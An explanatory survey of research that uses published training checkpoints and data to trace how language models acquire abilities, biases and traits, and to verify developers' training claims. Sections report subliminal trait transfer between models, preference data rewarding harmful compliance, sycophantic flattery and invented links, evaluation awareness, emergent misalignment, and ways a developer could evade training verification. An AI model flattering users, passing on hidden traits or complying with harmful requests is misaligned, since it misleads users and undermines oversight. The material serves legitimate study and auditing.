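Pythia-1B's accuracy on a test of verb agreement rose from chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed level, but its features kept changing. Bayazit and colleagues compared the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the word fragment "-ans" faded, with shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at the three checkpoints. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Spelling cues seem to have given way to grammatical categories while accuracy stayed level. In OLMo-1B, accuracy was mostly flat after 33 billion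 tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. The feature labels are interpretations, made by people reading the passages that activate each feature most. The method needs text as well as checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder on 400 million tokens, taken from the model's own training data for Pythia and OLMo and from a public web corpus for BLOOM.

A model's outputs can also lag behind its activations, so a test score can date an ability later than the network learned it. He and colleagues found that at step 1,000, Pythia-1B rated "is" above "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When they passed the same internal state through the final checkpoint's output layer, "are" ranked higher. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, a simple classifier reading the activations could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while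 the model's own answers were still at chance. The researchers then trained small models that differed only in how fast the output layer learned. Speeding it up closed the gap sooner but barely changed the final loss. Two training recipes can therefore show an ability at different steps even if the rest of the network learns it equally fast. The lag mostly affects the first few thousand steps, when many of the best-known transitions also occur.

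A similar gap between what a model's activations encode and what it outputs can appear much later in training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy in recalling obligations from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, but the accuracy of a classifier reading its activations did not detectably decline. The model may have kept the information and stopped using it.

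### Passing on a preference and acquiring one

In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. In a typical experiment, researchers fine-tune a "teacher" model until it is very likely to answer "dog" when asked for its favourite animal. The teacher then generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers also becomes more likely to answer "dog". Developers often train one model on another's output, and deleting explicit mentions of a trait from that output may not stop the trait from spreading.

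The first group to report subliminal learning found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer between such models in Pythia and DataDecide, though it was much weaker than between copies of the same model. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unmodified model. When the Pythia teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students ended above every control, and the median gain in the animal's probability among those students was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% of students ended above every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

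Tang and colleagues then used checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter Pythia to study how the effect develops during training. When the same checkpoint was both teacher and student, transfer was weak for much of the run and then rose sharply, at a time that varied between seeds. Even early checkpoints took on the preference almost perfectly when fine-tuned, so weak teachers did not explain the low early transfer. The researchers therefore paired each of 13 checkpoints between steps 75,000 and 143,000 with all the others, using each as both teacher and student. Later students generally acquired more of the preference when the teacher was a late checkpoint, and later teachers generally passed on more of it when the student was a late checkpoint. The step-85,000 checkpoint was better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one.

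A simple product described the results well:

$$\text{transfer}(i,j) \approx T_i \, S_j$$

Here $T_i$ depends only on the teacher's checkpoint and $S_j$ only on the student's. The formula also corrects for how close together the two checkpoints are. Across 13 grids of this kind, the formula predicted 90–97% of the variation in pairs left out of the fit.

A second set of experiments showed that models can pass on the preference before they can acquire it. The student learned from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities, which carry more information than numbers do. In all 33 grids, a teacher from step 2,000 influenced late students, but late teachers had almost no effect on a student from step 2,000. The ability to pass on the preference appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the ability to acquire it between 2,000 and 4,000. Both appeared far earlier than the sharp rise in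 the number experiments, which also used different teachers and training data, so subliminal learning does not begin at any single step.

Tang and colleagues found pairs of models in which one passes more to the other than it gets back. Finished models are enough to show this, but only checkpoints can show that the abilities to pass on traits and to pick them up develop at different times within one training run. In practice, a model that fails to pass a trait to a copy of itself may still pass it to another model. The evidence comes mostly from preferences for animals in very small models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often needed so much training that the students' general language ability suffered.

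### When undesired traits arise

Few studies date an undesired or safety-relevant trait within pretraining. More compare the stages of post-training, where Ai2 publishes a model after each one.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured social bias in over 780 checkpoints. The tests use pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and its counterpart with "diligent", and count how often the model gives the stereotype the higher probability. The researchers had to rely on sentence probabilities because early checkpoints often could not give a valid answer to a question. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the share of stereotypes preferred rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed about level through mid-training and post-training. From step 2,000 onwards, the model's preferences also followed how often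 the words occur together in its training text. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the post-training these models received left the bias largely in place. Post-training aimed at stereotypes might do better.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for traits closer to the concerns of AI safety. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it writes as, for example, a cruel character and when it writes as a harmless one. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model generates text makes the text crueller. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, usable vectors existed after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. The 17 checkpoints studied included some from before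 that point, so this model does have public checkpoints from very early in training. The vectors may have formed even earlier, since the method works only once a model writes coherently.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 would mean the same direction), yet they still steered the fully post-trained model. Preference training, the stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers, did the most to weaken the "evil" vector and the "sycophantic" vector, which makes a model agree with its user whether or not the user is right. The results on Apertus-8B were similar. Having an "evil" vector doesn't show that a model tends to be cruel, since any model that can write a convincing villain probably has one. The checkpoints showed how early the vector appears, but anyone with just the base model and the finished model could have found that it carries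 over from one to the other.

Of the comparisons of post-training stages, which vary in quality, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) is the strongest because it includes an intervention. It tested whether the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 can detect a change that researchers make to its activations. After the stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers, its rate of correct detections was 11.5 points below its rate of false alarms. After preference training, it was 9.8 points above. The researchers then trained the published checkpoint from before preference training on 5,000 of Ai2's preference examples and again got detection above chance, a test they could not have run on Olmo with only the finished model.

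*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined whether Olmo 3 can tell sound sources from unsound ones. The model's sensitivity to incoherent methods rose from 0.44 after the imitation stage to 0.61 after the last round of reinforcement learning, with a dip in between. Its sensitivity to fabricated statistics stayed close to zero, at 0.02 after the imitation stage and 0.06 at the end. Later training therefore did not cause this weakness, but because the comparison starts after the imitation stage, it does not show whether the base model already had it.

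*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared stages of Olmo 3 to study whether models recognise that they are being tested. On one scale, a judge model's scores were clustered near 0 for the base model and were mostly near the top after the imitation stage. But a second, coarser scale agreed with the first barely more than chance, and over half of the answers that scored zero on the second scale scored in the top quarter of the first. Much of the apparent jump may therefore be due to the scale used.

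Some questions of this kind can be studied without published checkpoints. Emergent misalignment is the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned models including DeepSeek-V3.1 and saved its own checkpoints every few steps. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task beforehand, so stopping early would often have avoided it. The study needed only the models' final weights to start from, which allowed it to use far larger models than any checkpoint suite contains.

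### Repeated runs and the size of the noise

Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes to check how much depends on the seed. Average scores and internal representations developed similarly across seeds, except in two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, where the training loss spiked and performance dropped. Someone who had only one of those two runs could easily have mistaken its setbacks for a normal stage of learning. Even runs with the same average score often get different questions right. Agreement between seeds on multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

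Yahia and colleagues found something similar for bias. Over ten seeds, the overall score on one benchmark varied by 3.9 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. Chance early in training could shape particular prejudices, or the benchmark could have too few good questions about appearance. Van der Wal and colleagues give the second explanation for the large spread in their own tests of gender bias.

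PolyPythias also included extra models meant to vary the starting weights while keeping the data order fixed. Tang and colleagues discovered that the starting weights of these models did not differ, and retrained two of them. Earlier studies that used those models to isolate the effect of the starting weights need to be rechecked.

Researchers can estimate a benchmark's noise with less compute by comparing late checkpoints from one run. Two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart near the end of a long run are almost the same model, so most of the difference between their scores comes from small, roughly random changes in the weights. If their scores differ by two points, a one-point lead on that benchmark is little evidence that one model is better than another. On a useful benchmark, the gap between good and bad models is much larger than the gap between neighbouring checkpoints.

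The results on bias show why this matters. Yahia and colleagues tested DataDecide models trained on different mixtures of two datasets. Mixtures with 25% and 50% of the newer dataset scored 61.8 and 61.4 on a stereotype benchmark, and the one with 75% scored 63.5. Across seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the standard deviation on that benchmark was 0.84. The first difference is half of that and is probably noise, while the jump to 63.5 is more than twice as large and may be real. (The models differ, so this is only a rough guide.)

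Checkpoints also show how large a model must be for a benchmark to track its progress. *How2Everything* (2026) introduces a test of step-by-step instructions and reports scores for successive checkpoints of OLMo 2. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose at each of eight pretraining checkpoints, from 0.09 to 10.43. The 1-billion-parameter model never passed 1.6 during pretraining, and its last three scores were 1.51, 1.49 and 1.59, so the test would be almost useless for comparing base models of that size.

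The same reasoning applies to scaling laws, the curves that developers fit to small models to predict the performance of larger ones. Each small model contributes one noisy point. Averaging the scores of its last few checkpoints reduces the noise, and the spread of those scores indicates how far off the prediction might be. Ai2's forecast for the largest Olmicro was off by 0.3 points, which is impressive only if the average score normally moves by more than that between neighbouring checkpoints. The spread between late checkpoints includes real progress as well as noise while the learning rate is still falling, and it leaves out differences between runs because the checkpoints share a seed. Most of the smaller models that van der Wal and colleagues trained lost accuracy between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so using only their final scores would make the curve look steeper than it is.

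### A mid-run checkpoint is not a smaller finished model

A checkpoint saved at 40 billion tokens of a longer run may not be equivalent to a model trained on only 40 billion tokens. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EvoLM* by comparing checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a 160-billion-token run with models trained for exactly those lengths, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. They then gave all four the same short training on 100,000 example answers and tested them on easy mathematics problems.

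| Model | General tests before fine-tuning | Easiest maths problems, solved in at least one of 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, own schedule | 46.4% | 17.9% |
| 20 billion tokens, mid-run checkpoint | 46.1% | 11.4% |
| 40 billion tokens, own schedule | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| 40 billion tokens, mid-run checkpoint | 49.1% | 9.4% |

The checkpoints trail models trained with complete schedules by only 0.3 or 0.4 points on general tests, but by much more on mathematics after fine-tuning. The direction of change matters even more for anyone studying how abilities form. Between 20 and 40 billion tokens, the checkpoints' mathematics score fell from 11.4% to 9.4%, while the models with complete schedules stayed level. A researcher who had only the checkpoints might have concluded that the model was getting worse at mathematics.

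This affects some of the other findings more than others, but it does not invalidate them. Claims about the order in which abilities appear within a single run are fairly safe, since the learning rate at a given step is the same for every task. Comparisons between models are weaker, because 100 billion tokens is a third of the way through Pythia's schedule but close to the start of Olmo 3's. Conclusions about how a checkpoint responds to fine-tuning, including those from the subliminal-learning experiments, are the most affected. A researcher can reduce the problem by training each checkpoint a little further while lowering the learning rate to zero, though this requires extra computation for every checkpoint tested.

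### Small models, and the option of training one's own

*How2Everything* also scored pretraining checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but the other pretraining studies described here stop at 13 billion parameters, and most of the detailed work on internal features uses models with 1 billion or fewer. Some evidence suggests that findings carry over to larger models. In van der Wal and colleagues' runs, measures of how internal representations develop correlated at 0.94 or higher between sizes, but the largest model had only 410 million parameters. The early reorganisation of Pythia's output layer is less clear in the larger and newer 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, where He and colleagues saw a similar peak but could not distinguish it from chance. No model in these suites has the abilities that matter most in current models, such as working on a software task for hours, so researchers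 cannot use the suites to trace how those abilities form.

Because much of this work uses small models, researchers can often train their own. Each of Aoyama and Wilcox's runs took about 70 hours on a single graphics card and covered 10 billion tokens, with checkpoints saved as early as 500,000 tokens. Training their own models also lets researchers change one thing at a time, such as the batch size or the speed of the output layer, which they can't do with a fixed set of checkpoints. They can also save checkpoints at points that public releases miss. Aoyama and Wilcox left out BLOOM because its first public checkpoint probably comes after the change they wanted to study.

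A published suite mainly saves researchers the cost of long runs and larger models. Ai2 reports that pretraining the largest Olmicro takes about 21,500 chip-hours, and the 45 PolyPythias runs processed 13.5 trillion tokens in total. Few university groups could pay for either to answer one question. All the measurements on published checkpoints described here need only the weights, so a developer could leave out the optimizer states with very little loss to this kind of research.

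A shared suite also lets findings build on one another. Because many groups study the same Pythia runs, He and colleagues could compare the reorganisation of the output layer with other changes already dated to the first few thousand steps, and see that they overlap. Private runs with different data and schedules would be harder to compare. But everyone who uses a shared suite also inherits its accidents and mistakes, as the faulty PolyPythias seeds showed.

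## Tracing behaviour to training data and checking how a model was made

A series of checkpoints can show when a model acquired a behaviour. To find out which training texts caused it, researchers also need the training data, and with that data they can begin even if they have only the final weights. The usual tool is the influence function, which estimates how the finished model would differ if its developer had left one example out of training. The method assumes, among other things, that training ran until no further improvement was possible. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that language models typically do not meet these assumptions, which can bias the estimates badly.

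The estimates can still be informative. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech used influence functions to study what kinds of text support Olmo 3's social reasoning. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), they sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in the training corpus and found that literature, customer-support exchanges and other writing about people were unusually influential. When they made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, its score on a social-reasoning test fell further than when it unlearned random literary documents. The study depended mainly on published training data. Checkpoints add a record of the weights when training reached each text.

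### Adding up influence over a training run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which estimates how much each training example $z$ lowered the error $\ell$ on a particular test example $z'$. A small update $\Delta w$ to the weights $w$ changes the error on $z'$ by about $\nabla\ell(w,z')\cdot\Delta w$, where the dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. A plain gradient step on $z$ has $\Delta w = -\eta\,\nabla\ell(w,z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so it lowers the error on $z'$ by about $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients.

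Replaying every step of a long run is impractical, so Garima and colleagues add up this quantity over $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla\ell(w_i,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_i,z')$$

A positive score means that training on $z$ helped with $z'$, and a negative score means that it hurt. Here is an invented example for a model with only two weights:

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Gradient on training example | Gradient on test example | Dot product | Contribution |
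|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | (2, 1) | (3, −1) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Last | 0.01 | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.01 | −0.0001 |

The total is about 0.65, so the training example helped considerably. Someone with only the last checkpoint would get −0.0001 and conclude that the example had no effect or was slightly harmful.

Researchers often use only the last checkpoint. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) says this is because computing gradients at several checkpoints takes too much computation. Garima and colleagues measured some of what is lost by using only the last one. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, scores from a checkpoint in the middle of the run agreed better with step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint did, because gradients shrink as the error levels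 off. In an image classifier whose training labels they had partly corrupted, an early checkpoint identified more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one identified more of the mislabelled trucks. Using several checkpoints, their method, TracIn, placed over 80% of the wrong labels in the top fifth of its ranking, while two rival methods placed under half there.

The image classifier went through its data 270 times, whereas language models train on most pretraining texts about once. For a language model, summing over all the checkpoints therefore estimates how much a text would have helped if the run had used it at every checkpoint. To estimate the text's actual effect, a researcher should use the checkpoint nearest to the step at which the run used the text, which requires the data order as well as the data. Even that checkpoint may be hundreds of steps away. *Understanding AI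 from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that relying on selected checkpoints can make the estimates less accurate.

### Correcting for Adam

The TracIn formula assumes plain gradient steps, but Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This can reverse the ranking of training examples by influence. Suppose recent gradients have been about 1 in size for one weight and 0.01 for another. Training example A has the gradient (0.1, 0), example B has (0, 0.01), and the test example has (0.1, 0.1). The plain dot products with the test gradient are 0.01 for A and 0.001 for B, so A looks ten times as influential. After division by the recent gradient sizes, A's step is (0.1, 0) and B's is (0, 1). The dot products become 0.01 and 0.1, which makes B ten times as influential as A.

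Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, built this correction into a method for choosing fine-tuning data. For each candidate example they compute $\Gamma(w,z)$, the update Adam would make next if $z$ were the whole batch. It depends on the example's own gradient and on the two running averages, $m$ and $v$. The score is

$$\text{Inf}(z,z') = \sum_{i} \bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(w_i,z'),\,\Gamma(w_i,z)\big)$$

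where $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during pass $i$ through the data. The cosine compares the directions of the two lists and ignores their lengths. Xia and colleagues chose it because short answers tend to have larger gradients, so a dot product favoured them too much.

As *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains, LESS takes both averages from a stored optimizer state. Researchers can produce that state without the model's developer, as Xia and colleagues did by fine-tuning briefly on a random 5% of the candidate data. They then scored all of the roughly 270,000 examples and found that training on the top 5% often worked better than training on everything. This is good evidence that the scores pick out useful data, but weaker evidence that they identify the cause of a given behaviour.

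Tracing pretraining is harder, because a short run cannot recreate the optimizer's averages ($m$ and $v$) from the middle of a long one. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) write that Pythia comes without optimizer states, so they left out $m$ and estimated $v$ from samples of the training data. They acknowledge that both choices could bias their results. They mainly studied the 1-billion-parameter model, and EleutherAI's raw files for that model do contain both averages, so they could have checked the effect of these choices directly.

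Tracing behaviour to training data requires having the data, and anyone who has it can approximate the averages stored in the optimizer state. Publishing the optimizer state therefore saves computation and removes a source of error, but it does not make any new kind of tracing possible.

### Measuring which weights matter

The optimizer state adds more when the training data are private. Adam's average of squared gradients resembles the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. Engineers use Fisher information to merge models, to delete unimportant weights and to protect old skills while a model learns new ones. The version they normally use for weight $j$ adds up squared gradients over a set of examples:

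$$F_j = \sum_{n} \left(\frac{\partial \ell_n}{\partial w_j}\right)^2$$

Computing the Fisher information requires a separate gradient for each example, and suitable data, which many developers do not release. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) tested whether Adam's running average of squared gradients could replace it. The two differ because Adam averages the gradients over a batch before squaring them. If two examples in a batch have gradients of 1 and −1, they add 2 to the Fisher information and nothing to Adam's average. Adam's average also includes gradients from earlier versions of the weights.

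These differences mattered little in most of the tests. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Task | Fisher information | Adam's average | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight text models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| Merging sentiment classifiers by another method | 94.0 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Deleting 75% of an image model's weights | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Choosing which fine-tuned weights to keep | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
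| Learning ten image tasks in sequence | 76.0 | 75.3 | 61.8 |

The lead for Adam's average in the top row is probably noise. When Li and colleagues merged the best checkpoint of each model instead of the last, the Fisher information scored higher, at 59.0 to 55.1. In a sixth test, on predicting which dataset would be most useful to train on first, neither measure was consistently better, and both beat ranking the datasets by size. Calculating the Fisher information took over eight hours for the eight-model merge and over 14 hours for the sixth test, while loading Adam's average took less than a second.

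The substitute works less well under some conditions common for language models. Lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.95 reduced the score on the image-task sequence from 75.3 to 72.8. That task also depends on the absolute size of the numbers, and Adam's average scored 61.5 without rescaling, no better than the baseline. Li and colleagues did not test any large modern language model. The optimizer state from a Muon run provides the substitute only for the few parameters that AdamW handles.

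### Forecasting what a model will memorise

Behaviour is easiest to trace to training data when a model repeats its training text word for word. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a developer could predict this before paying for a full training run. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They tried to forecast which passages the largest Pythia model would memorise, using either smaller, fully trained models or that model's own earlier checkpoints.

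Precision is the share of the forecast passages that the finished model memorised. Recall is the share of the memorised passages that the forecast included. Recall matters more to a developer worried about private text, because every passage the forecast misses ends up in the finished model. The second column uses the paper's rule that training compute is proportional to model size times tokens.

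| Forecast from | Share of the 12B model's training cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 12B checkpoint | 16% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 12B checkpoint | 58% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 12B checkpoint | 86% | 0.94 | 0.92 |

A positive forecast was usually right, but a negative one gave little reassurance until the run was nearly over. Biderman and colleagues call the results largely negative. Checkpoints also had no clear advantage over smaller models: at 58% of the cost, the smaller model caught more. (The comparison is rough, because the checkpoint rows cover only the first 23 million sequences of the training data.)

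Exact repetition is an imperfect measure, since a model can complete a predictable passage without ever having trained on it. Lesci and colleagues instead measured how much training on a text improved the model's predictions of that text. They borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{memorisation} = (Y^{\text{seen}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{seen}}_{\text{before}}) - (Y^{\text{unseen}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{unseen}}_{\text{before}})$$

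Here $Y$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to a group of texts. Suppose it rises from −100 to −94 for texts that the model trained on between two checkpoints, and from −101 to −97 for texts it never trained on. General improvement accounts for 4 of the 6 points, leaving 2 for memorisation. The final weights can supply only the later value for each group. Researchers can still use them to compare seen texts with unseen ones, but the result is noisier and assumes that the two groups were equally hard to begin with.

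Lesci and colleagues applied the method to about 14,000 training passages and 2,000 unseen ones, using Pythia models trained on the deduplicated data. Training on a passage had a stronger immediate effect early in the run, when the learning rate was high, but later updates overwrote much of it. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had memorised the most recent passages best. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. If a model should learn from a text without memorising it, Lesci and colleagues suggest placing that text early in the run. The original Pythia paper had found that a text's position in the training order made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistical methods.

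They also found that a 410-million-parameter model predicted the 12-billion-parameter model's pattern of memorisation well. This is compatible with the earlier failure to forecast memorisation, because they measured how it changes on average over a run, whereas Biderman and colleagues tried to predict which individual passages a model would repeat.

In 2026, Eichin and colleagues got better forecasts of which individual passages a model would memorise. They used 128 passages, half of which the finished 1-billion-parameter Pythia had memorised, and trained a simple classifier on the model's error on each passage and how the passage's gradient lined up with the training updates. At step 10,000, 7% of the way through the run, the classifier was 90.6% accurate, compared with 84.4% using the error alone. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 88.3% and 77.3%. Memorised passages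 are a small minority of a real training set, so the same error rates would produce many false alarms there.

Eichin and colleagues also report that the error on memorised passages starts to differ from the error on other passages within the first 1% of training, and conclude that much memorisation happens very early. This is plausible for passages that occur many times in the data, but some of their memorised passages occur at most five times. With the data in random order, such a passage has less than a 4% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps. The early gap for these passages is more likely to exist because the text was easy to predict, or resembled other text, than because the model had already memorised it.

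### Tracing harmful answers to preference data

The most practical results come from post-training, where datasets are small enough for researchers to edit and retrain on. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied a fault that appears during preference training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Before this stage, the model refused to write false claims about a competitor, but afterwards it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

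Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes how researchers traced a change in behaviour between two checkpoints to preference data. They took harmful prompts that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one answered, ran both responses through the earlier checkpoint, and subtracted the refusal's activations from the harmful answer's. The average difference gave them a direction that represents the change. They computed a direction for each preference pair in the same way, subtracting the rejected response's activations from the preferred one's, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the first. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

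To test whether these pairs were responsible, the researchers removed the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and repeated preference training from the published checkpoint. Harmful answers fell by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those 30,000 pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. Twenty AI models had generated the data, and leaving out data from the four worst cut harmful answers by 84%. When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, a version of LESS adapted to preference data worked less well than the activation method and needed 128 chip-hours rather than 12. However, LESS and an AI judge did better when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs.

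*Anatomy of Post-Training*, which Goodfire published in June 2026, describes a method for predicting such changes before training. The method runs the preference data through a model and measures which internal features separate preferred responses from rejected ones. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, these predictions explained 90% of the variation in what models went on to learn ($R^2$ = 0.9). Goodfire found that the roughly 260,000 preference pairs Ai2 used for Olmo 3 included examples that weakened refusals by rewarding harmful answers presented as fiction. It also found that the data taught models to invent web links and to flatter people who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Goodfire's corrections restored the refusals but only partly removed the invented links and the flattery.

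In its September 2026 account of this work, Ai2 lists the files Goodfire needed: preference data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations. The list does not include optimizer states. Goodfire writes that most of its case studies trained Llama models on Ai2's data, and those studies needed the preference pairs but not Olmo's checkpoints. The OLMo 2 study did need the checkpoint from just before preference training, to detect the change and to repeat that stage.

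Some changes in behaviour have no obvious source in the training examples. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examined which brands Olmo 3 favours after preference training. A search of 260,000 preference pairs for recommendation requests found only three in which the preferred answer named the model's favoured brand. Tastes the search did not cover also changed. When asked to choose a sauce, the 7-billion-parameter model said pesto 5% of the time as a base model and 67% of the time after preference training. Other AI models had judged many of the pairs, and their tastes may have spread through judgements unrelated to brands or sauces. Ranking individual pairs would probably not reveal a cause spread thinly across so many of them.

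### Testing a developer's account of its training

All these methods depend on the developer having described its training data truthfully, which checkpoints can also help to test. In 2021 researchers proposed "proof-of-learning", in which a developer establishes its claim to a model by handing over checkpoints and data from the run. A checker picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and sees whether the result matches the later checkpoint.

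Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted this idea to catch a developer that hides what it trained on. If the checker starts from checkpoint $W_{i-1}$ and arrives at $\hat W_i$, while the developer claims $W_i$, the error is

$$\frac{\|\hat W_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac12\left(\|\hat W_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)}$$

The double bars measure distance. The error is 0.05 if both runs moved the weights 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, and about 1.4 if they moved 10 units in unrelated directions. The proposal uses weight checkpoints, but for a model trained with Adam the checker should also have the optimizer state. Without it, the repeated stretch of training drifts away from the original even if the developer was honest.

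Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so Choi and colleagues developed a test that needs less compute for the remaining stretches. Models briefly fit the text they have just trained on better than other text. In GPT-2 and Pythia, this advantage was greatest, on average, at the first checkpoint after the text appeared. If a developer invents a checkpoint or skips much of the declared data, the pattern is missing. Their checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute used in the original run.

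The authors describe their tools as heuristics, and list several ways in which verification can fail:

- Small differences between machines prevent exact repetition, so the checker has to tolerate some error, and a dishonest developer can hide within it.
- Sampling will almost certainly miss a few undeclared examples. This is a serious gap if the worry is a small set of dangerous documents.
- A developer can choose "random" starting weights that already lie close to the finished model, then invent a short and plausible path between them.
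- It can also craft or reorder data so that honest-looking updates lead wherever it wants.

Choi and colleagues block the last two by having the developer commit to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the data order. The developer has to make this commitment before training, so publishing checkpoints afterwards cannot replace it. The checker also needs access to the data and weights, which a company may share with a trusted auditor but not with the public.

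An entire training run can be repeated if someone is willing to pay for it. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, September 2026) describes how Google engineers did this for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They converted Ai2's untrained starting weights for use with Google's own training software and chips, then trained for the full 1.41 million steps. The model's error followed Ai2's published curve and ended at the same level. They also reproduced mid-training, but not the long-document stage or post-training.

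At one point the new run seemed to be doing better than the original because a bug in the data loader had led the model to memorise its training text. Only tests on unseen text revealed the problem, so comparing training curves alone would have been misleading. The most useful files were the data, the recipe and Ai2's logs and evaluations. The starting weights may have been unnecessary, since a shorter run from Google's own random weights followed the curve closely for 50,000 steps.

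The reproduction is strong evidence that Ai2's published recipe produces a model as good as Olmo 3, but weaker evidence about what went into Ai2's own weights. The Google team used a simpler learning-rate schedule and the publicly released version of the data mix, and the results still matched, so a developer could presumably omit a small part of its data from its account without a reproduction like this exposing it. Repeating short stretches of training between saved states is a stricter test. When a machine failure interrupted Google's mid-training run, the team resumed from a saved state and repeated 127 steps, and the logged error was identical at every step. A checker with the same hardware and software and the full training state might therefore need to allow only very small differences, which would make it harder for a dishonest developer to misreport its training.

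## Continuing training from a published state

A checker who repeats part of a run wants to arrive at the weights the developer declared. Most people who pick up someone else's run want different weights, in a model that knows another language, a specialist field or last year's news. A published run can offer them three starting points:

| Starting point | First steps | What the user must supply |
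|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Smooth at a low learning rate, but the error rises if the rate goes back up | Optimizer averages and a new learning-rate schedule |
| Weights from before the learning rate fell | Training goes on at the old rate, with a brief jump in the error if the averages start empty | Optimizer averages and a final fall in the learning rate |
| Full training state from before the learning rate fell | No jump, because the next step is the one the developer would have taken | A final fall in the learning rate |

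### What reuse saves

A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens is $C \approx 6ND$. For each token, computing a prediction takes about two operations per weight, and computing the gradient takes about four more. For the largest Olmicro, over all three stages, this gives

$$6 \times (2.7\times10^{9}) \times (5.27\times10^{12}) \approx 8.5\times10^{22}$$

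Training on another 100 billion tokens would take about $1.6\times10^{21}$ operations, or 1.9% of the original run's total. At the speed of Ai2's pretraining run, this would take about 420 chip-hours, or a little over two days on one eight-chip machine.

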